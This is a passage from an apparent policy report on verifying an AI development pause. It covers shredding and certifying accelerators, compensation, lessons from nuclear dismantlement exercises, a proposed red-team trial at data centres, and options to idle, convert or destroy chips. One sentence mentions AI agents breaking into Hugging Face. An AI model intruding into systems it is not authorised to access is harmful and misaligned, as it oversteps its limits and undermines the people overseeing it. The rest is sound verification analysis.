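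6. The inspectors weigh each crate's boards before shredding and the fragments afterwards. A shortfall suggests that somebody has taken boards or fragments out.
7. They sieve the fragments and take a sample. This reveals pieces that are too large, and boards whose packages the host had already removed.
8. The host and the inspectors sign the certificate. A host could otherwise invent a destruction, or later dispute a real one.
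9. The Technical Body takes the accelerators off the inventory the same day and adds their identifiers to a permanent list of destroyed units. The host then cannot claim the same accelerator twice or give its number to one that it never declared.

The later steps cannot make up for poor authentication. Fragments can show that a board carried a large processor and several memory stacks, but not that the processor worked. A broken H100 is therefore the best substitute for a working one, and only the test job and checking the board against its tag would expose it.

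A host could fake destruction more cheaply by shredding boards whose processors have been removed. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* reports that the factories that take processors from gaming cards sell the bare boards and coolers second-hand. If there were a similar trade in accelerator boards, a host could buy real boards without processors. An inspector would notice the missing processor as soon as the cooler came off, which is a good reason to remove coolers before shredding.

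Cameras should also cover the area where the crates are stored. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors in the alleged smuggling of servers to China claim surveillance cameras filmed the dummies being relabelled. The footage would have exposed the trick if the auditors had seen it before they looked at the servers, so inspectors should review footage of the storage area before opening the first crate. Shredding would at least stop a host from showing the same dummies twice.

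### What weighing and sampling can catch

The total weight is nearly useless as a check because some material always escapes as dust or sticks inside the machine. If inspectors allow for a 1 percent loss from 200 tonnes of boards, 2 tonnes could go missing undetected, which is 1,000 accelerators at 2 kilograms a board.

Weighing each crate separately solves most of this. The boards in a crate weigh 64 kilograms, so a 1 percent allowance is 0.64 kilograms, less than a third of one board's weight. If anyone removed a board between the scales and the shredder, the bin of fragments would be 2 kilograms short. A host could make up the difference by dropping scrap metal into the bin, so inspectors should keep control of the bins and put a camera on the shredder's outlet.

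Removing only the packages would be harder to notice by weight. If a package weighs 50 grams, taking one from a crate changes the weight by less than 0.1 percent, well within the allowance. But packages should make up 2.5 percent of the fragments, so a well-mixed 1-kilogram sample should contain about 25 grams of them. If the host had stripped half the boards, the sample would contain about 12 grams. The sample would not reveal one stripped board, so an inspector has to see each package as it goes in.

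Letting inspectors take samples away may reveal secret designs, because a laboratory with an electron microscope can learn a lot about a chip from a piece 5 millimetres wide. The inspectors could instead examine the samples on site, with a simple microscope that both sides have approved, and then return them to the bin.

Each crate's certificate should record the identifiers and tags of the 32 accelerators, the seal numbers, the time, the machine, both weights, the sieve size and the sample result. It could also include a hash of the video, so that either side could later show that the recording had not been edited. Destroying 100,000 accelerators would require 3,125 certificates. If one crate fails a check, the other 3,124 certificates remain valid, and only the 32 accelerators in that crate stay on the inventory.

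### Time and cost

A line that destroys one accelerator a minute, eight hours a day, gets through 480 a day and takes about 208 days to destroy 100,000. Four lines running day and night at the same rate destroy 5,760 a day and finish in about 17 days.

Shredding one board a minute amounts to 120 kilograms an hour, a light load for an industrial shredder. Preparing the boards takes longer. If a technician needs ten minutes to take a board out of its server, remove the cooler and pack it, each line needs ten technicians to keep up. With two inspectors per line, four lines running three shifts a day would need 120 technicians and 24 inspectors. That is about a quarter as many inspectors as the OPCW has for the whole world.

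The faster schedule costs no more in labour, because each schedule takes about 2,500 person-days, or $2.5 million at $1,000 per person per day. Machines, travel and testing might double or triple that. Scher and colleagues imply a 2025 price of $31,000 per accelerator, which would make the accelerators worth $3.1 billion, several hundred times the cost of destroying them.

Destroying accelerators quickly matters more for safety than for cost. Halfway through the slow schedule, after more than three months, the host would still have 50,000 working accelerators. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about accelerator speed, these could pass the 10²⁴ limit in less than six hours. Accelerators awaiting destruction must therefore stay sealed and without power.

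A crude first step, cracking each logic die in a hydraulic press, could shorten this dangerous period. At perhaps 15 seconds a board, 20 presses could process 100,000 boards in 21 hours. Removing the boards first would take longer, about 33 hours for 500 technicians on each of three daily shifts at ten minutes a board. Once cracked, the accelerators could not compute, and the shredders could destroy the memory over the following weeks. The host could not reverse this step, so it would probably agree only if the other parties were doing the same at the same time.

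Larger reductions would need many more shredding lines. Four lines would take 521 days to destroy 3 million H100s, which Clymer estimates is roughly Google's capacity, and forty lines would take 52 days. The same capacity takes less time to destroy if it consists of newer accelerators, because each counts as several H100-equivalents but takes about as long to shred as one H100.

### Scrap and compensation

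Once the fragments pass the sieve, an ordinary smelter can recover the metals without an inspector following them. This is a considerable advantage over plutonium, which still needs guarding after a warhead is dismantled. Shredding circuit boards produces harmful dust, so the shredders need enclosures and filters.

Selling the metals will recover very little of the accelerators' cost. If a tonne of boards contained 200 grams of gold and gold sold for $100 a gram, 200 tonnes would yield $4 million, about 0.1 percent of what the accelerators cost. The owner would recover more by keeping the rest of the server. The ordinary processors, fans and casings have other uses, and the Technical Body could authorise their sale. It should be stricter about coolers and bare boards because they could be used to make dummies.

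Someone will have to compensate the owners of destroyed accelerators. Scher and colleagues note that the US Constitution allows the government to take private property for public purposes if it pays appropriate compensation. They make this point about moving accelerators to supervised sites, but owners would have an even stronger claim if the government destroyed their hardware.

The sum depends heavily on how the accelerators are valued. If they lose their value evenly over five years, 100,000 H100s that were two years old would be worth about $1.9 billion instead of $3.1 billion. The agreement would also change the price, because a ban on large training runs would lower it by reducing demand, while a limit on new production would raise it by making existing accelerators scarcer. It may be fairest to use market prices from before the negotiations became public.

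A flat payment for every accelerator would encourage fraud, because owners could buy dead ones cheaply and hand them in as their own. Basing the payment on the result of the test job would remove most of the profit from this, and paying only after the Technical Body accepts the certificate would give owners a reason to get the records right.

### Accelerators that break or retire

Accelerators also leave service in ordinary operation, and under Article V, paragraph 7, a broken one counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. The rule is needed because broken accelerators can be repaired and resold. If a shop can fix an H100 for $2,800 and sell it for $31,000, it can afford to pay a lot for a broken one.

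A large site may have many failed accelerators. Industry sources told BNN Bloomberg that an NVIDIA accelerator generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. At that rate, a site with 100,000 accelerators would need between 55 and 137 repairs a day. An annual failure rate of 5 percent would mean only 14 a day. The higher estimate is based partly on accelerators that had run around the clock for years without the maker's support, so a well-maintained site should have fewer failures. Inspectors should find out the actual rate before they decide how much storage and staff they need.

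Repairs can hide salvage, because a workshop that fits a new package to an old board is left with the old package, which may work or may need only a small repair. A simple rule would be to give the workshop a new package only when it hands in the old one for shredding. If the workshop replaces the board instead, the tag and the fingerprint stay with the old board, so an inspector has to authenticate the accelerator again and tag the new board.

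Warranties would need changing too. NVIDIA usually replaces a faulty accelerator during the warranty period, normally three years. If the faulty accelerator had to go back to NVIDIA, each return would be a transfer that needs 14 days' notice and approval. It would be easier for inspectors to destroy it at the data centre and for NVIDIA to accept the destruction certificate instead of the accelerator.

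A site that replaces all 100,000 of its accelerators over five years would put 5,000 into its sealed store every three months. One shredding line could destroy those in about ten working days.

Baker suggests storing chips for a period before destroying them, as an alternative to witnessing the destruction. By the end of that period the chips would be unusable or obsolete, so it would matter less if the host kept some. This might work while each generation of hardware quickly overtakes the last, but it would work badly under MIRI's draft, which bans research into faster AI chips. A stored H100 would then remain close to the best hardware available, and better algorithms would make it more useful every year.

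Accelerators reported destroyed in a fire or flood should stay on the inventory until inspectors have matched the remains to their records and shredded them. If a host reports that a fire destroyed 500 accelerators, some may have only smoke damage, and a few might have left the building before the fire started. If the inspectors find only 450 packages in the debris, the other 50 count as missing. Fifty H100s would need about eight months to reach 10²⁴ operations.

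Replacing retired accelerators would make it more profitable to fake their destruction. Scher and colleagues would let the agreement's governing council limit the production of new AI chips, while leaving enough to replace ageing ones. If hosts received one new accelerator for each certificate of destruction, which is the obvious way to share them out, a host that shredded a dummy would keep the old accelerator and receive a new one. Inspectors should therefore test retired accelerators as carefully as those that an agreement orders destroyed.

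## Rehearsing the procedures at a working data centre

The estimates of ten minutes to check a server, two minutes to check a seal and six hours to restart a site are guesses. If they are wrong, an agreement could need twice as many inspectors as planned, or give a host far more time to cheat than intended. Governments could test these estimates by rehearsing the procedures first. They have rehearsed inspecting nuclear warheads since the 1960s, and the exercises with detailed public reports all ran into problems that their planners had not foreseen.

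### Real and fake bombs in 1967

In the 1960s, the United States offered to move uranium from nuclear weapons to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union did the same. Each side would have had to show the other that it was destroying real weapons, ideally without revealing how to build them. To see whether this was possible, the US government ran Field Test 34 between June and October 1967. The test was part of a research programme that the Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) set up in 1963, according to FAS's *Project CLOUD GAP*. Military officers played the inspectors and followed 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes through four weapons plants.

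*Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1969) reports that inspectors who could only examine, measure and weigh the objects from outside recognised 3 percent of the fakes. With radiation detectors and X-ray plates as well, inspectors recognised 62 percent. The planners had expected 75 percent with this equipment, because they had designed one of the four types of fake to deceive everybody. The inspectors also called 9 percent of the real weapons fake, partly because they were guessing.

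The inspectors did much worse in the laboratories that measured the recovered uranium and plutonium. The plants' technicians secretly interfered with 187 of the 504 steps, for instance by swapping samples or altering instruments, and the inspectors caught only seven. Most of those seven were caught because the technicians made mistakes. One technician remarked in front of the inspectors that somebody had changed part of an instrument the night before. The cheating became harder to detect as the technicians practised, and the last inspection team, made up of professional scientists, caught none of it. ACDA recommended that inspectors have complete control of any laboratory they rely on. The equivalent for accelerators is for inspectors to bring their own reference unit and test job.

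Some of the most useful findings concerned mundane problems. When inspectors compared the weight of a batch of weapons with the weight of the resulting material, the totals differed by up to 800 pounds, which was about 3 percent of the batch but nearly the weight of all the nuclear material in it. These discrepancies arose because the scales were unreliable, each plant kept its records differently, some metal went up the smelter's chimney, and inspectors made mistakes converting kilograms to pounds. Empty containers were also a security problem, because inspectors could work out the dimensions of a weapon's nuclear core from the container that had held it.

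ACDA concluded that planners cannot anticipate every problem. It recommended another full rehearsal, with the same buildings and types of weapon, before any foreigner watched a real destruction. Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, had expected few surprises from the test and still thought afterwards that it was of doubtful value, according to the commission's memo *Project Cloud Gap* (November 1967). They noted that under the American proposal it didn't matter whether the weapons were real, as long as the agreed amount of uranium was transferred. That reasoning was fair for uranium, but it doesn't apply to accelerators, because each dummy shredded may leave a real accelerator in working order.

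### Later exercises

Britain and Norway held two exercises at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway, in December 2008 and June 2009. They swapped roles, so Norway played a nuclear-armed state called Torland and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. A cobalt source stood in for the bomb. The inspectors had to search rooms, people and containers for hidden radioactive material with hand-held detectors. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a paper by the two countries, describes the searches as very time-consuming.

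Both teams had instructions to cooperate in those exercises. In December 2010, the planners made the host less cooperative. Britain now played Torland, at an Atomic Weapons Establishment site, and its team had instructions to put security first and not to volunteer help. It refused to hand over maps, insisted on supplying and operating all the equipment, and limited each visit to 75 minutes. The inspectors thought this meant 75 minutes in the room with the weapon container, but the host was counting all their time in the building, including the time they spent changing into protective clothing.

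The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012) also reports a gap in the custody of the seals. The inspectors picked seals at random and took some away to test. They were supposed to keep the rest in sight until the host fitted them, but both sides lost sight of them on the way. Inspectors of a data centre could easily make both mistakes. If an agreement gives them two hours "in the hall", it should specify whether the two hours start at the security gate. The seals also have to be carried through that gate, where inspectors could lose sight of them.

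Other exercises also used invented countries and role-playing teams. In 2010 and 2011, the United States and Britain played Tachonia and Avalonia, which negotiated their own monitoring rules and then used them to verify the dismantlement of an Avalonian warhead (Hauck and Russell, *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*, 2016). FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* concludes that the participants' confidence in that process was easy to disrupt. In 2017, the two countries joined Norway and Sweden for LETTERPRESS, an exercise at Honington, a former British weapons base (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program*, 2017). In March 2023, UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, ran an experiment at Menzingen in which instruments correctly cleared an empty container and flagged one that held depleted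 uranium (UNIDIR, 2023). Its partners also ordered satellite images to see whether they could monitor the lockdown of the site.

France and Germany held a nuclear disarmament verification exercise called NuDiVe at Jülich, Germany, in September 2019, with some 30 experts from 13 countries, according to the Global Partnership's *NuDiVe 2022 Exercise*. The leader of the NuDiVe inspectors said in NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* that working with the equipment had revealed unforeseen problems, such as managing time. Evaluators of the 2019 exercise thought the seals took too long and recommended more flexible procedures. The organisers therefore wrote a short checklist for the second exercise, in April 2022, and let the teams change the order of the steps.

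Universität Hamburg's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* describes what went wrong. The host had notionally dismantled a warhead and put the nuclear material, represented by a weak radioactive source, in a container. The procedure was to seal the container immediately, in the same room. Members of the host team wrongly thought they needed equipment from another room and suggested moving the container there first. The inspectors present agreed without asking their leader. The unsealed container went to a room nobody had searched, with one inspector watching it. One of the two cameras there stopped working. The terminal for the electronic seal then developed a fault, and the host's technicians brought in a spare that nobody had declared authenticated.

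The inspectors reported that they could not confirm the dismantlement. This was the right conclusion on the evidence they had, although the host team was confident that no material could have gone missing. The evaluators now wanted people to follow the procedures strictly, which was almost the opposite of the 2019 advice. Too little preparation may explain the problems better than too much flexibility. The pandemic had prevented the teams from meeting beforehand, many participants knew only the checklist, and the checklist and the full procedures gave different limits on how many people could be in the room.

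Governments also held trial inspections at chemical plants while negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. Trials are most useful at that stage, because negotiators can still change the rules.

### Trials on AI hardware

Experiments on accelerators have been much smaller. The power measurements by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson each used a single H200. They tested a measurement rather than an inspection, and involved no inventory, seals, rival teams or destruction of hardware.

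Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* on a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people from companies, universities and research groups planned the next steps. Some wanted to build small demonstrations of network taps with ordinary components. Cankaya describes the field as tiny and short of people and money, and thinks that almost nobody in mainland China works on verifying AI treaties. About 60 people met for two days in April 2026 at the event that led to Andersson Sundén and colleagues' study of inspections, but they analysed data on past treaties and did not test hardware. The procedures for shutting down and destroying accelerators have therefore probably never had a field trial, unless a government or company has held one privately.

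### Faults that look like cheating

Cankaya argues that any such trial has to begin by finding out which faults occur at an honest site, how often and why. If a record doesn't match the hash that the host gave the inspectors, the host may have altered the record, but a cosmic ray may also have flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software may have mishandled an unusual case. Cheating can go undetected if the parties dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, but treating every mismatch as a violation will soon collapse the agreement. The parties therefore also have to agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a finding of either error or cheating.

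Inspectors can't tell whether broken seals are evidence of tampering unless they have a record of how often seals break by accident. Suppose they find 38 broken seals among the 6,250 on the racks of a site with 100,000 accelerators. If accidents break one seal in 1,000 between visits, there should be about six, so somebody has almost certainly been opening racks. But an honest site would also have about 38 if accidents break six in 1,000.

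NuDiVe 2022 suggests that honest faults also tend to come in groups. An unsealed container, an unsearched room and a failed camera occurred together there, as a thief would have arranged. These faults weren't independent. The camera failure mattered only because the host had already moved the container into the room that the camera covered. If inspectors assumed that the faults were independent, and that each happened by chance in one operation in 100, they would expect all three together only once in a million operations and might feel sure that the host was cheating. People under time pressure improvise when something goes wrong, which leads to further mistakes. A trial should therefore record which faults occur together as well as how often each occurs.

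The host has a reason to exaggerate its fault rate during this period, because a high baseline would give it more room to cheat later. Kimpson's detector was vulnerable in the same way during calibration. The organisers should therefore investigate the cause of every fault and compare fault rates at several sites, preferably in rival countries.

### A trial in three stages

The trial could start in a hall that is not in use, where mistakes would do the least harm, then move to one row of a working hall, and finish with accelerators that their owner was about to throw away. The sizes, times and prices below are planning assumptions.

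| | Unused hall | Row of a live hall | Disposal batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | The whole hall is off and stays off | One row is off while its neighbours work | Every listed accelerator has been destroyed |
| Size | 100 racks, 3,200 H100s | 20 racks, 640 H100s | 320 accelerators in ten crates |
| Duration | 12 weeks | 3 weeks | 1 week |
| Cost to the host | Little if the hall is retiring, about $4.6 million if it is new | About $650,000 in lost rent | About $160,000 in lost resale value |

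Each stage needs five groups of people. The **host team** consists of the company's engineers. The **inspectors** are mostly electricians and hardware technicians, who work in pairs and preferably come from another country. A **red team** plants discrepancies and tries to cheat, without telling the engineers who deal with the inspectors. The **controllers** know about every planted discrepancy, log the faults and can stop the exercise. **Security observers** from the company record which of its secrets the inspectors could have learned.

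The groups should wear different colours. At NuDiVe 2022, outside technicians wore the same red shirts as the host team, and the inspectors complained that there were far too many hosts in the room. Inspectors also need a direct line to their leader, so they don't have to decide alone whether to let somebody move a container.

**An unused hall** could be awaiting either commissioning or retirement. The work would go roughly as follows:

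1. In the first week, two inspection teams check the inventory. At ten minutes a server, the 400 servers take them about four days. The red team has planted dummies and false labels in half the racks, so any alarm in the other half is a false one.
2. In the second week, the host cuts the power. Inspectors test for voltage and install 200 rack seals, along with cameras and meters.
3. For the next four weeks, nobody plants anything, though the inspectors don't know this. The controllers log every broken seal, lost image and strange reading, and find out why it happened.
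4. For another four weeks, the red team tries to run or remove accelerators. It might lay a hidden cable, copy a seal or play an old recording to a camera.
5. In the eleventh week, the host restarts the hall as fast as it can.
6. In the last week, the inspectors submit their report before the controllers reveal what the red team did.

In a new hall, 3,200 H100s at $31,000 each cost about $100 million. If they lose their value evenly over five years, a 12-week delay costs about $4.6 million. The delay would cost much less in a hall that was still waiting for its grid connection, but inspectors would then need a generator to test sampled accelerators, and nobody could time a full restart. A hall that is about to be retired seems the better choice. Staff would cost another $1.5 million, for 25 people at $1,000 a day each. They would do about six person-years of work, compared with 43 for Field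 Test 34.

**A row in a live hall** is a more realistic test because engineers are repairing nearby machines and customers are using them. The host moves the row's jobs elsewhere and disconnects its feeders. Inspectors then test for voltage, seal the racks and monitor the row for two weeks while normal work continues around it. The red team's main task is to run a hidden cable from the next row to a few of the sealed racks. In the third week, the host restarts the row and reconnects it to the network.

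At an assumed rent of $2 an hour each, the host would lose about $650,000 if 640 accelerators were out of service for three weeks. If 1 percent of them failed on restarting, replacements would cost about $200,000 more. The host will want the right to stop the trial if customers notice any effect. Field Test 34 had a similar rule against disrupting production, so inspectors sometimes had to rush their work or do it in the wrong order. The schedule for a live hall should include several spare days.

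**Destroying a batch due for disposal** tests the whole route from the rack to the destruction certificate. Some of the batch's 320 accelerators must still work, or the test job could not distinguish them from broken substitutes. If 32 work and each would have sold for $5,000, the host gives up $160,000 in sales. The red team might swap a working board for a dead one, copy a tag or remove the processor from a board. The inspectors authenticate, seal, weigh and shred the boards, then sieve the fragments. Shredding one board a minute takes under six hours in total, and preparing the boards takes 53 hours of technicians' time.

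Shredding also destroys the evidence of the red team's work, so the controllers should examine every board themselves just before it is shredded. Otherwise nobody could establish later whether the inspectors had missed a dummy. The weighing needs particular attention, because inspectors would be unlikely to notice a missing board if their scales and record-keeping were as poor as the worst in Field Test 34. The error there was 3 percent, which for a 64-kilogram crate of 32 boards is 1.9 kilograms, almost the weight of one board.

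### Scoring the results

The obvious measure is the share of **planted discrepancies found**, but a small trial gives only a rough estimate of the inspectors' true detection rate. Suppose the red team plants ten discrepancies and the inspectors find them all. If their true detection rate were p, the chance of this would be p¹⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.74. The organisers can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the inspectors would find at least 74 percent of such discrepancies. If the inspectors miss one of the ten, that figure drops to 61 percent.

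| Discrepancies planted, all found | 95% lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

These figures apply only to the kinds of discrepancy that were planted. Inspectors who find 59 dummy servers may still miss a cable under the floor. The controllers should also distinguish between a dummy that an inspector examined and passed, which is a failure of the test, and one that was never in the random sample.

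Results on **false alarms** need the same caution. If 300 tests on genuine accelerators produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, or about three in every 300 tests. If four weekly checks of 200 seals find none broken by accident, the true rate of accidental breakage could still be nearly 0.4 percent, or 23 seals a week at the full site. The organisers would have to combine results from several trials before inspectors could rely on them.

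**Inspection time per rack** determines how many inspectors an agreement needs. At ten minutes a server, a rack of four servers takes 40 minutes. In Field Test 34, one group of inspectors took 26 minutes per weapon on its first batch and 16 on its second, so a trial should time the first and last racks separately. Otherwise it might overestimate how long experienced inspectors would need.

The host can easily distort the **restart time achieved**. A host that appears slow to restart can argue for fewer inspections, so the organisers should pay the crew a bonus for speed. If a site of 100,000 H100s takes six hours to restart, as assumed, inspectors would have to return every 13 hours to enforce the limit of 10²⁴ operations. If a motivated crew needed only two hours, inspectors would have to return every nine hours.

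The security observers should count the secrets exposed, because inspectors often fail to notice them. Inspectors in Field Test 34 recorded on average only 56 percent of the classified information they were exposed to. After the rehearsal, a separate group of engineers could read the inspectors' notes and try to reconstruct the hall's network design.

Some runs should contain a serious violation and others none, and the organisers should score the inspectors on whether they reach the right conclusion in each, not on whether they give a positive verdict. Inspectors who sense that everyone wants a positive verdict may give one too easily. The evaluators at NuDiVe 2022 noticed that its organisers seemed disappointed when the inspectors could not confirm the dismantlement.

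### Whether a friendly host is a fair test

A trial with a friendly host will probably make the procedures look better than they are, because a company that volunteers wants the trial to succeed, unlike a state that plans to cheat. The exercises give this some support. When the British host put security first in 2010, the inspectors got less information and less time than in the cooperative exercises. The UK-Norway Initiative also concluded that a helpful host could increase confidence in the whole process.

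A red team can correct for part of this. The technicians in Field Test 34 worked for the host's own plants, yet they cheated successfully 96 percent of the time in the laboratories. Most of the detections came from their mistakes, so a state that practised for years would presumably be caught even less often. Cankaya similarly points out that a state can secretly test attacks on copies of the monitoring equipment until they work reliably. The red team should therefore get its own copies of the seals, cameras and meters several months in advance, and should win a large prize for every trick that the inspectors miss.

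A state that had found a reliable way to cheat would not reveal it in a rehearsal, so success against a red team is only moderate evidence that the procedures would work against a hostile government. Failure is much stronger evidence that they would not, because inspectors who can't catch a few contractors with a modest budget won't catch a state. A trial with a friendly host can also measure ordinary faults, working times and restart times, if the organisers guard against the host's reasons to distort them.

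Testing should continue after an agreement takes effect. A separate office of the inspectorate could plant discrepancies at real sites, with the host's consent but without telling the inspectors. If the office planted ten a month and the inspectors found every one, the office would need six months to show that they were catching at least 95 percent.

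## Idle, convert or destroy: which to demand, and the problem of hidden chips

Governments could learn from rehearsals how reliably inspectors can confirm that accelerators have been shut down, converted or destroyed, but not which of these to demand. Supporters of a pause disagree about that, partly because they fear different AI systems and partly because some trust monitoring more than others. All their proposals share a weakness, because inspectors can check only the accelerators that somebody has declared or found.

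### Keep the chips and watch them

Scher and colleagues would let most declared accelerators keep running. They assume that training new models is dangerous but running existing ones is safe, that inspectors inside the buildings can tell the two apart, and that the host will switch off the hardware wherever inspectors can't. They also expect other countries to have time to stop anyone who openly breaks the agreement. If all this is true, destroying the hardware would make the world lose its existing AI services for little extra protection. They admit that they may not have found the best balance, but point out that gathering the chips into a few known sites would also make them easier to disable in an emergency.

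The assumption about existing models looks weaker now than in 2025, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Barnett (2026), a co-author of the draft, explains in *The Closing Window* that the assumption matters because a frontier model might need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run. If somebody trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to control even small clusters. They also couldn't confirm that its owner had deleted it, because the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and anyone with access can copy them. Barnett regards powering everything off in front of rival inspectors as a last resort, because it gives up all the economic benefits of inference.

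Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, would also keep chips running. As *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes it, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Data-centre chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt their work at any time. This would be much faster than sending electricians, but a government might be tempted to use the software in an unrelated dispute. Chips hidden before the software existed also wouldn't have it.

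AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a simpler stopgap of making companies use all their computing for inference. The accelerators would then be fully busy, which is when inspectors find hidden training hardest to detect.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", in which factories would switch to inference-only chips for about ten years. Owners would phase out their older chips once there were enough of the new ones. Two of the researchers, Wesley Holliday and William Fithian, explained the plan to Nautilus.

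The proposal assumes that a chip can be good at inference and practically useless for training. The most restrictive designs fix the model's internal numbers, called weights, in the chip's wiring, so the chip can't train that model further. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) describes one such design, which encodes the weights in the three-dimensional routing of metal wires. It also notes that a chip with fixed weights must still store and move the intermediate results of each calculation. Such a chip therefore needs some ordinary memory and arithmetic, and inspectors would have to check that the designer hadn't left room there for adjustable weights.

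Inspectors should be able to confirm fairly easily that these chips run the approved model, by giving a sampled chip some questions and comparing its answers with the model's. They would also need to compare the chip's layout with an approved design, because matching answers would not show that the chip can do nothing else.

According to Mint, model-specific chips already exist, but they don't appeal much to buyers because developers replace frontier models so often. A pause would remove that problem. It might also create companies with a financial interest in continuing the pause, since their chips would lose value as soon as a better model appeared.

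Verifying the phase-out is harder. Fithian thinks a handful of governments could control the production of new chips. For existing chips, he relies on the records companies make when they buy them and when they write them off against tax. A business that hid $10 million of equipment from the tax authorities would lose a large deduction. Until the old chips are gone, inspectors would check that they aren't being used for training, or that their owners have set them up to make training difficult, for instance with slow network cables.

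Fithian says the verification tools are still in development and will take time to become reliable, but he is optimistic because he thinks a serious violation would have to be enormous. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's frontier model, used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and he says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

The phase-out would probably take years. If there are 20 million training-capable chips and owners retire 4 million a year, 12 million will remain after two years. Until the phase-out is complete, the hardwired pause would depend on the same monitoring as MIRI's draft. The Mint article doesn't specify whether owners would shred the old chips or store them, and a government could put stored chips back into use. The article suggests keeping some training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research.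 A preserve with 10,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ limit in three days, so it would need inspectors at all hours.

### Dismantle the supply

Some advocates of a pause would go further and stop the production of advanced AI chips. *we need a hardware moratorium now*, a post on LessWrong, argues that governments can control chip factories because they are so hard to hide, but can't control the spread of algorithms and data, and that controlling how companies use their chips is impractical. *systematically dismantle the ai compute* adds that Chinese espionage has failed to reproduce TSMC's methods because no single employee knows how to make its chips. If such a company broke up, a rival probably couldn't rebuild it from stolen files.

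This is a strong argument about future chips, but it doesn't address the millions that already exist. The LessWrong post claims that a data centre is easy to hide, which would make those existing chips more worrying. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes a more optimistic view of whether states could identify and monitor all the relevant facilities. Closing factories could also do harm well beyond AI, since those that make advanced AI chips make processors for other products too.

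Another LessWrong post, *ai breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable ai pause*, proposes basing the limits of a pause on how long a cheater would need to reach dangerous capabilities, citing the Iran nuclear deal as a precedent. It argues that today's models already help researchers build their successors, so each step towards danger takes less time than the one before. A pause that starts later would therefore need tighter hardware restrictions to give the same warning time.

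### Prepare first, decide later

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't convinced that slowing AI is worth the downsides. Fist and Khan work at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They and their colleagues accept that AI companies are moving quickly towards automating their own research, but think it is less clear how much this will speed up AI progress or how dangerous it will be. They also worry that a political backlash could produce crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

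They therefore look for policies that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small. An intervention should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. Shredding working accelerators would clearly fail the second test. If pacing became necessary, they would set thresholds for dangerous automated research and give companies incentives to move resources to safer work after crossing one. They want governments to develop verification technology now, so that countries that distrust each other could make an agreement later.

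This seems sensible but incomplete. Barnett also favours cheap measures that keep a pause possible, but argues that the option may disappear while governments wait, because chips are spreading and training is becoming more efficient. Nobody may know when it has gone. A government that wants to postpone the decision should therefore at least start counting accelerators, since it can't easily reconstruct years of missing sales records.

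### What a party must do to train again

The three outcomes leave a party with very different amounts of work before it can resume training. All but the last three rows of the table use the earlier examples for a site with 100,000 accelerators.

| Condition of the hardware | What the party must do | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Running under monitoring | Start a training job | Seconds |
| De-energised, nothing removed | Restore power and restart | 6 hours |
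| De-energised, power supplies and switches held abroad | Replace the missing parts | 45 days |
| Converted by slow cables | Refit the fast ones | 7 hours |
| Replaced by inference-only chips | Recover stored chips or make new ones | Days if the old chips are in storage, otherwise as for destruction |
| Destroyed, factories still working | Take over new production | Weeks to months |
| Destroyed, supply chain dismantled | Rebuild the industry | A decade or more |

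The ten-year figure comes from Scher and colleagues, and it depends on dismantling the supply chain as well as the chips. If the world's factories made 5 million accelerators a year (an assumed figure), a government that seized their output would have another 100,000 in about a week, or longer if the factories first had to convert from making another product. Destroying accelerators without watching the factories could therefore delay a government less than storing a few thousand switches in another country.

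Access to factories is also unequal. Fithian says that China still can't make advanced chips without foreign equipment, so it might recover more slowly than the United States if both destroyed their stocks. China would probably want inspectors in the factories before it destroyed any chips.

How much these differences matter depends on how long training takes. If the dangerous model needs as much training as Astra, a host that restarts in six hours still has four to six months of work ahead, and a resident inspector would give other countries ample warning. Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations, the restart and the training together take less than a day. Much of the disagreement between MIRI and the hardwired-pause researchers comes from this difference in training time. Hardware that restarts quickly is tolerable to someone who fears only models beyond today's frontier, but anyone worried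 about much smaller training runs needs it to restart slowly or not at all.

The warning time may also shrink during the pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country six months behind the leader. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. But if both countries keep adding chips during a pause, with computing capacity doubling every six months, a secret project that starts two years into the pause needs only 5.7 months to catch up. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive for voluntary cooperation after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months, well short of the five-year pause in Plan A.

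These dates depend on payoffs and growth rates that Gan assumed for illustration, so they aren't forecasts. But the mechanism is plausible, and it applies to idle chips as well as those in use. A country that switches off its accelerators but keeps buying more will be able to break out faster every year. Limiting the production of training-capable chips would prevent this, whatever happens to the existing ones.

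### Chips that nobody declared

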